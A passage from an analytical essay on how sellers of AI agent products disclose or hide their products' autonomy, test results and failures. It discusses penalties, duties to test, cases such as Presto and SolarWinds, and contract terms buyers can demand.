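Unravelling also requires everyone to agree on what counts as good news. Buyers all prefer more apples to fewer, but they can disagree about autonomy. A sales director may want a product that handles complaints alone, while a security reviewer at the same company wants one that asks permission. The seller then has a reason to exaggerate the product's autonomy to the sales director and play it down to the security reviewer.

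The consultancy Gartner (2025) calls this exaggeration "agent washing", which means rebranding chatbots, assistants and older automation software as agents when they have no substantial ability to act by themselves. In June 2025 it estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents were genuine. The estimate deserves caution because Gartner gives no method and sells advice on such purchases, and because any count depends on how one defines "agent". Products have also improved greatly since then, so more of them may now deserve the label.

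Demand for agentic AI gives sellers a motive to stay silent or vague about what their systems can do, though it is harder to establish how many do so. In a poll of 3,412 people who attended a Gartner webinar in January 2025, 61% said their organisations had already invested in agentic AI. Attendees are probably keener on the technology than most people, but they are also the people sellers want to reach.

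Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders, overstated the system's autonomy. Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?* quotes the company's claim that the system "consistently takes over 95% of the orders without any human intervention". A few months later, Presto indicated in its filings that people helped with 70% of orders.

Both figures could come from the same restaurants. The US securities regulator, the SEC, found in a January 2025 order that Presto's reported rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff. Workers abroad, mainly in the Philippines and India, were processing the vast majority of customers' orders in the version built on Presto's own technology. The SEC's order concerned misleading statements to the public and in company filings, and does not establish what the restaurants knew.

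The case also exposes a weakness in the autonomy levels used here, which Feng and colleagues define by the user's involvement. A restaurant whose staff never touched an order would have had an L5 product, although a person had handled most of the orders. Buyers have good reasons to want to know about such workers, because they can see customers' data, they may be too few on a busy evening, and the product's results depend on them. The approvals field in an agent disclosure should therefore cover the seller's employees as well as the buyer's own staff.

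At the security review, sellers may be tempted instead to understate their product's autonomy. Some universities gave only a light check to products with no significant data, so a seller could save weeks by describing its agent as a drafting tool. It may not have to lie to do this. If a product asks for approval by default but can also run without it, the seller can call it "fully autonomous" in the brochure, describing its maximum level of autonomy, and "human-supervised" on the security form, describing the default.

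A buyer can catch a seller giving different answers in the brochure and the form if the sales director and the reviewer talk to each other and compare the two documents. A single record with both levels would be more dependable, because the seller would have to give everyone the same answer.

### Other ways to avoid a plain answer

A seller can avoid bad results by not testing. In Dye's setting this is usually a mistake, because a seller that tests can publish a good result and hide a bad one. The average gain from testing is (1 − *T*)²/2, or about 0.17 when half the market has tested. A duty to publish every result would remove that gain. Tested products would then sell for 0.5 on average, and so would untested ones, because buyers would know that silent sellers had no results. Any cost of testing would then be a reason not to test. If sellers can choose whether to test, a duty to disclose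 results could therefore leave buyers with less information than before.

Some sellers report only their best results. The clearest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the organisers let a few companies test several models privately and publish only the score they preferred. It identified 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release and ten from Google between January and March 2025, but none from academic laboratories.

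Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private models' final scores, so they tested the advantage themselves. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine others in between. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but accepting the result for identical copies requires little trust in their motives. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a company that enters the same model often enough will eventually get a high score by chance.

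The same thing can happen with a helpdesk product. Suppose an assistant decides 96% of complaints correctly. If the seller runs ten separate tests of 200 complaints each and reports only the best, it can typically advertise about 98%. That figure is true, but the buyer also needs to know that there were ten tests. Milgrom's result depends on the buyer knowing how many pieces of information the salesman has. Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard publish every score and limit private entries, for example to three per company at a time.

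Grossman's analysis covers only statements that someone can check. He gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify because "best" has no definite meaning. "Human in the loop" has the same defect in a brochure for an AI agent. It might mean that an employee approves each refund, or that an employee could read the log next week. A careful buyer would assume the least reassuring meaning that fits the words and ask the seller to correct it if it is wrong.

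A seller can avoid a buyer's review by staying just under the threshold that triggers it. If a buyer's policy required a full review of any agent that pays out more than $500 without approval, a seller could set the agent's limit at $499. If the policy applied only at L5, the seller could add an approval button that lets a clerk accept 200 refunds with one click, and call the product L4. A single record would not reveal this, because $499 is a reasonable limit. Someone with many sellers' records could look for an unlikely number of products just below the threshold. The pollution audits in Gujarat had that pattern.

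A seller can avoid disclosing an ability before the sale by adding it afterwards. If it plans to add refunds next spring, it can truthfully tell the retailer this autumn that its product can't issue them. Unravelling doesn't protect the retailer here, because it relies on the threat of a lower price or a lost sale, and the retailer has already signed. The retailer can't punish silence until renewal. A late addition doesn't prove bad faith, though. The city employees who described vendors bringing AI into existing contracts couldn't tell whether a vendor had timed a feature to avoid review or had only just finished it.

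A seller asked how its assistant behaves under attack may send the system card of the underlying model, which doesn't cover the seller's own tools and settings. Presto, by contrast, left its supplier out. According to the SEC, it failed to disclose that for a time a third party owned and operated the speech recognition in every unit Presto had deployed. In both cases, the buyer is likely to attribute one company's results to another company's product.

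A seller can hide an unfavourable fact among many others. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the available facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and a rational buyer concludes only that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Suppose the helpdesk seller has six test scores, 99, 98, 97, 90, 72 and 40, and the retailer has time for three. The seller shows it 99, 98 and 97, and the retailer can infer that the others are 97 or lower, which is little help in guessing the 40. Sending all six scores in a 90-page document, with the 40 on page 83, has much the same effect. A summary with prescribed contents would prevent the seller from choosing which scores the retailer sees.

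### What "unknown" and "withheld" would change

The rule that a seller must mark each gap as unknown or withheld works on gaps. Many of these tactics don't leave one.

| What the seller does | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|
| Doesn't test | The buyer sees "unknown" where there would have been a blank, but still has no results |
| Reports only its best results | None, because the field contains a true figure; the record also needs the total number of tests |
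| Uses vague terms | None if any wording counts as an answer; the field has to offer fixed choices |
| Stays just under a threshold | None, because the answer is complete |
| Adds the ability after purchase | None at the time of sale, when "none" is the correct answer; the seller has to revise the record before the update |
| Points to the model developer | The seller must write "unknown" wherever the developer's tests don't cover the finished product |
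| Buries the fact in volume | None, and the extra entries may hide it better |

The rule could be powerful against plain silence. In Dye's setting, sellers with bad results benefit from silence because buyers confuse them with sellers that have no results. If everyone marks the gaps honestly, a seller with bad results has to write "withheld", so buyers can then assume the worst and unravelling starts again. Unravelling would still stop short where sellers have real secrets to protect, since buyers could not tell a seller guarding its methods from one hiding a failed test.

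A dishonest seller will write "unknown", and if nobody finds out, the cutoff doesn't change. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, assumes that firms under a duty to disclose still weigh the cost of complying against the penalty for being caught. The same calculation applies here. Suppose half the sellers have tested, and a false "unknown" carries an expected penalty of 0.2, a fifth of the price of the best product. A seller at the cutoff now compares *T* with the value of an "unknown" product minus 0.2, and the cutoff falls from 0.41 to about 0.23. To stop every false "unknown", the expected penalty would have to reach 0.5. If only one false answer in ten were discovered, its penalty would have to be five times the price of the best product.

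## Penalties, duties to investigate and protection for secrets

A seller that writes "unknown" to hide a bad test result will stop only when it expects to lose more than it gains. Let *G* be the gain from hiding the result, *p* the chance that someone finds out, and *F* everything the seller would then lose, including fines, damages and repaid fees. Concealment pays when

*G* > *p* × *F*

Suppose the helpdesk seller would lose $200,000 in sales by admitting that hidden instructions can make its assistant pay refunds. If the seller has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $200,000 / 0.05, or $4 million, to deter it. Only one in 20 such sellers is caught, so its penalty has to outweigh what all 20 gained.

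Many small sellers don't have $4 million. If a seller has only $1 million to lose, no fine will deter it unless the chance of detection is above 20%. Raising that chance to 50% would cut the necessary penalty to $400,000, which more sellers could pay. Delay also weakens penalties, because a seller that discounts future money by 10% a year would treat a $4 million fine five years from now like a fine of about $2.5 million today.

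Customers can check answers about actions, triggers and approvals themselves, so false answers about these are much more likely to be detected than false answers about test results or past failures.

### Why punishing lies can discourage testing

If the law punishes only known falsehoods, a seller can skip a test and truthfully write "unknown". Suppose a test against hostile emails costs $20,000 and has a 40% chance of revealing a weakness that would cost the seller $200,000 in sales. For a seller that intends to be honest, the expected cost of testing is $20,000 + 0.4 × $200,000 = $100,000. Skipping the test avoids that cost, so the seller has a financial reason to test only if a good result would win enough new business, or if finding the fault early would save it money later.

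A duty to test removes this advantage, and it is easier to enforce than a ban on lying because an inspector only has to ask for the test report. If inspectors caught nine in ten sellers that had not tested, a penalty of about $111,000 would be enough.

The duty to investigate would have to define a test. Otherwise, a seller could send the helpdesk assistant 30 polite emails and report that none led to a refund. For this assistant, the duty could specify the kinds of attack and a minimum number of attempts, and require the seller to keep every result. Someone other than the seller would have to update the attacks regularly, since sellers would soon learn to block the published ones.

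Sellers should also have to investigate warnings. If a customer reports a refund that nobody can explain, the seller might have ten working days to find the cause and correct the record. Without this duty, a seller could ignore complaints and keep writing "unknown".

US law already covers part of this problem. The False Claims Act punishes fraud against the federal government, and its definition of "knowing" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. One settlement under the Act came close to punishing a company for not looking for flaws in its products. According to the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the government alleged that Illumina sold gene-sequencing machines without an adequate programme to find and fix security flaws in their software.

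The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can also act against sellers that make claims without evidence. Akin Gump's *FTC Continues Efforts Against Deceptive AI Practices* describes the agency's 2024 case against IntelliVision, which advertised its face-recognition software as free of racial and gender bias. The FTC alleged that the company's claims were false or unsubstantiated. Requiring evidence for claims makes a seller test before it advertises a result, but a seller that advertises nothing about hostile emails can still avoid testing.

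### What false statements have cost

The cases below cover statements to customers, investors and an insurer. Most ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

| Company | What it allegedly told others | How the problem surfaced | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illumina, 2025 | Its machines' software met recognised security standards | A former director sued | $9.8 million |
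| ILC, 2026 | It was owed payment under contracts whose security terms it knew it hadn't met | Its former cyber-security director sued | $13 million |
| Honeywell Aerospace, 2026 | The same, for one network | A former employee sued | $2.04 million |
| Aero Turbine, 2025 | The same, for an Air Force contract | The company reported itself | $1.75 million, shared with its investor |
| SolarWinds, 2023–2025 | It had sound access controls and password rules | Russian hackers broke in, and the SEC sued | No penalty; the SEC dropped the case |
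| International Control Services, 2022 | It required a second proof of identity across its systems | A ransomware attack | A $1 million insurance policy |
| Evolv, 2024 | Its AI scanners detected all weapons | An FTC inquiry | Some schools could cancel their contracts |
| Air AI, 2026 | Its AI could replace customer-service staff | An FTC case | $50,000 of an $18 million judgment |

Insiders exposed three of the four False Claims Act cases in the table. The Act lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (Starks, 2026) reports that ILC's former cyber-security director will receive $2.35 million. The Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026) puts the former employee's share at $375,823. In these two cases and Illumina's, the insiders' shares were 18% to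 19% of the settlement.

A similar reward could help with AI agents, because the engineers who run a seller's tests know which results the seller leaves out. It would help less at a company of five people, where everyone may own shares and the seller could easily guess who had talked.

The Justice Department treated Illumina's claims as false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. By the same reasoning, a false statement about a refund tool would break a disclosure law even if nobody had stolen a refund.

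These penalties may be too small to deter companies from hiding problems. At a 5% chance of detection, even ILC's $13 million would cancel out a gain of only $650,000. Nobody knows the true chance, because companies that hide a problem successfully don't appear in the figures, but it is probably low. McLean, of the law firm Akin Gump, quotes a Justice Department official who counted nine cyber-security settlements in the past year, worth $52 million in total. Nine is a small number for an industry in which one defence agency found that three-quarters of the companies it assessed fell short of the requirements.

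The cases are also slow. The allegations against ILC went back to 2018 and those against Illumina to 2016. A seller of AI agents might replace its product dozens of times before paying for a false statement about the first version.

#### SolarWinds: specific claims and vague ones

SolarWinds, the company whose compromised updates led to the federal attestation scheme, had posted a "Security Statement" on its website describing its password rules, access controls and development practices. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, accusing them of overstating the company's security. According to *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, 2025), the judge dismissed the claims about press releases, blog posts and podcasts in July 2024 as "non-actionable corporate puffery", meaning praise too vague to be false. Only the claims about passwords and access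 controls in the Security Statement survived. The SEC later acknowledged that SolarWinds had put in place many of the practices the statement described, and it dropped the rest of the case in November 2025.

The ruling gives sellers a legal reason to prefer vague language, because a specific claim such as "no refund without approval" is easier to test, and to punish if wrong, than "enterprise-grade safety". This is another reason for a disclosure to offer sellers fixed choices.

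According to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*, industry leaders also feared that the case would discourage honest security staff from writing down the flaws they found, in case the records were later used against them. A disclosure law could avoid this by punishing sellers for leaving a known flaw out of the record or for failing to look for flaws, and by protecting internal reports that led to a correction.

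#### The insurer that took its policy back

International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer, bought a cyber-insurance policy from Travelers in April 2022. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2022), Travelers alleged that ICS had said it required a second proof of identity for email, remote access, servers and other systems, but used one only on its firewall. The law firm Browne Jacobson explains that Travelers found this out after a ransomware attack in May.

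Travelers sued on 6 July, arguing that it would not have issued the policy if it had known. Seven weeks later, both sides asked the court to cancel the policy from its first day, and ICS agreed that the policy would cover no claims, according to Insurance Journal (2022).

This was much faster than the government's cases, partly because Travelers could refuse to pay money it still held. A retailer that has paid a year in advance has to get its money back from the seller, while one that pays monthly can stop paying.

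#### The FTC's cases and its current inquiry

The FTC's case against Air AI concerned a product much like the helpdesk assistant. In its 2025 complaint, the FTC alleged that the company had advertised "conversational AI" that could replace human customer-service representatives. DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025) adds that the company claimed the tool could operate autonomously. Many of the other allegations concerned promises about how much customers would earn.

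Air AI collected about $19 million from entrepreneurs and small businesses, according to AI Law Wiki's *News FTC Air AI Settlement 2026*. The FTC settled for an $18 million judgment but suspended all but $50,000 of it because the company and its operators couldn't pay. That is about a quarter of one per cent of what the company collected. The settlement also bans them from selling business opportunities, which may deter others more than the payment. If small sellers had to carry insurance or post a bond before selling agents that can spend money, customers could recover some of their losses.

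The FTC gave Evolv's customers a different remedy by requiring the company to let certain schools cancel contracts that generally ran for several years. Evolv had claimed that its scanners would detect all weapons and cut staffing costs by 70%, but they missed a seven-inch knife later used in a school stabbing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, the company says that the FTC challenged its past marketing, not the core effectiveness of its product, and that the schools would have 60 days to decide whether to cancel.

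FTC commissioner Holyoak (2024) supported the complaint but objected to the right to cancel. But that right may help a buyer more than a fine paid to the government, because it lets the buyer drop a product that doesn't do what the seller promised.

The FTC is now examining larger companies. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that each company received 50 pages of demands covering safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. On 26 October, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

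The FTC could use the incident files and the marketing to compare what the companies knew with what they told customers, which no ordinary buyer can do. The agency was still gathering evidence in late October, so the inquiry doesn't yet show how existing law applies to claims about agents.

### Trade secrets

Sellers have good reasons to keep some of an agent disclosure private, but not all of it. A competitor can buy a subscription to the helpdesk assistant and learn which actions it takes, what triggers it and which approvals it offers. The seller's instructions to the model, training data and methods for blocking attacks are harder to copy and may deserve protection.

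Buyers seldom need all of those details. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that a customer worried about the origin of training data could accept a signed statement, a certificate or an outside assessment that the data meets its requirements. Similarly, the retailer could accept an outside tester's summary of how often attacks succeeded, without seeing the defences. The tester should write the summary, because a seller could leave out the worst result.

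The seller could also file the full record confidentially with a regulator, an auditor or an escrow company, which holds documents for others and releases them under agreed conditions. The buyer would learn nothing from the filing alone, as with the SBOMs that manufacturers show only to authorities. But the filing would show what the seller knew by that date, so the seller couldn't later claim ignorance.

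It could also help buyers interpret the answer "withheld", because the body holding the file could read the withheld pages and confirm that they contain no failed test of an action on the seller's list. That would cost money, and buyers would have to trust that body.

### Help to attackers

An honest entry under "known failures" could help a thief. The retailer needs to know how often test attacks on the helpdesk assistant succeeded and which setting prevents the loss, but not the wording of the successful emails, which a thief could copy.

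Sellers could therefore divide the record into three tiers. Anyone could read the list of actions, triggers and default approvals, because buyers need these to compare products. Customers and serious bidders would also see failure rates and ways to reduce the risk. Only auditors and the people repairing the product would see the attacks. Each customer's settings would stay with that customer, since criminals could use a public list of shops that pay refunds without approval to choose targets.

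Information in the middle tier would leak, because an attacker can become a customer for the price of a month's subscription, and a document sent to 500 companies will not stay secret for long. Sellers should therefore leave out anything that would be dangerous for an attacker to know. Even the public tier might draw attention to a weak product, but an attacker can already email a complaint to find out whether the assistant pays refunds.

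Secrecy about an attack also needs a time limit, or a seller could use it to avoid repairs. The seller might have 90 days to fix the fault before customers receive a fuller description.

### Duties that grow with the agent's authority

Imposing the same duties on every seller would favour large ones, which can spread the cost over more customers. Exempting small companies would be simple but would leave out some of the riskiest products, since a five-person company can sell an agent that can empty a bank account. The duties could instead depend on the permissions the seller asks the buyer to grant.

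| Most the agent could do with the permissions requested | What the seller would have to provide |
|---|---|
| Read and draft | The actions, permissions and triggers |
| Make changes that the buyer can undo | The full record and results of the seller's own prescribed tests |
| Make irreversible changes up to a fixed limit | The same, with an outsider repeating a sample of the tests |
| Make irreversible changes without a limit | Full outside testing before sale and after each important change |

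The rule has to use the permissions the seller requests, because the seller doesn't know what each buyer has granted. The rule would have put even the first version of the helpdesk assistant in the bottom row, because the seller requested a standard account for it, and that account could pay refunds without a limit. To avoid the cost of outside testing, the seller would probably have requested read-only access instead.

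After the update, the seller could move up a row by adding a daily limit on refunds. It could also try to cheat by splitting the product into one agent that reads emails and another that pays, so the rule would have to count connected agents together. A limit of $10 million a day should not qualify, so someone has to set a ceiling for each type of product.

Standard forms would reduce costs further. Friedman and Leiserson warn that if every customer demands its own version of an AI bill of materials, sellers will have to present similar data many times and customers will need special systems to read it. They expect companies to respond by opposing the requirements altogether.

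### Correcting mistakes

Heavy penalties can make honest sellers so cautious that their disclosures are useless. If a wrong answer could cost $4 million, a seller may write "unknown" in every field it isn't certain about. A safe harbour would reduce that risk by waiving the penalty for a seller that corrects an error promptly and before anyone else reports it.

The Justice Department already gives partial credit to companies that report their own security problems. Aero Turbine, an Air Force contractor, failed to apply some security controls and let a software company in Egypt receive sensitive files. According to the Justice Department's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M*, the contractor and its investor reported the problems in writing, cooperated and made prompt repairs. The government gave them credit, but they still paid $1.75 million.

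A seller that finds its own mistake will compare the cost of confessing with the expected cost of staying silent. If confessing costs $1.75 million and the chance of detection is 5%, silence is cheaper unless the full penalty exceeds $35 million. Aero Turbine may have thought detection was much more likely than that, or wanted to keep its government work. Most sellers would confess only if the safe harbour made it nearly free.

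A dishonest seller could exploit that by winning a three-year contract with a false answer and correcting it the following week. The safe harbour should therefore waive the public fine but leave the customer's rights intact. If the retailer could cancel the contract and get its unused fees back, the seller would gain little.

### Terms a buyer can ask for now

A contract can establish some of these penalties, duties and protections without any new law. It can also make the seller responsible for a wrong answer whether or not the seller knew the truth, so the seller gains nothing by failing to test. The wording below illustrates this for the helpdesk assistant.

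| Term | Possible wording | Effect on the update |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | "The product can take no action that the current record does not list." | An unlisted refund breaches the contract |
| Notice of new abilities | "The seller gives 30 days' notice before adding an action or trigger, or removing an approval." | The retailer learns about refunds a month before they start |
| Right to refuse | "New actions stay off until the customer switches them on. Refusing them does not affect security fixes or price." | The assistant goes on drafting replies |
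| Repayment | "The seller repays losses from any action that was unlisted or that the customer had refused." | The seller bears the cost of the refunds |
| Exit | "If the seller cannot keep a new action off, the customer may cancel and recover unused fees." | The retailer can leave before renewal |

A warranty about actions suits agents better than the usual promise that software will meet its specification. Bristows points out that the usual promise is hard to apply because an agent may respond differently to the same input, and recommends defining which kinds of action are within the system's intended scope. Friedman and Leiserson similarly note that a difference between a component list and the product can be a breach of contract on its face. Under a warranty about actions, the retailer would only have to show that the assistant paid a refund and that the record didn't mention refunds.

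Bristows also advises the parties to agree on who is responsible when an agent acts within its technical permissions but outside what the customer intended. Without such a term, the seller could point out that the retailer had given the assistant an account with permission to pay refunds. The contract should also cover harm done before the customer notices it, and the help the seller must give during an incident.

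The right to refuse is harder to provide with cloud software, because all customers may run the same version. The seller can still give each customer a switch for each new action, as OpenAI did when it let administrators keep dots off. If the seller stops supporting the old way of working, the retailer will need its settings and logs in a format another product can use. Bristows recommends agreeing on this before signing.

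A warranty protects the retailer only up to the amount it can recover from the seller. Many sellers' standard terms cap damages at about a year's fees, and a start-up may not have even that much. The retailer should ask for a higher cap on losses from unlisted actions, or for proof that the seller has insurance. Large retailers may get these terms, but smaller ones will often have to accept the standard contract. A small retailer can still choose a monthly plan, give the assistant a read-only account, and ask its billing provider to block refunds from that account.
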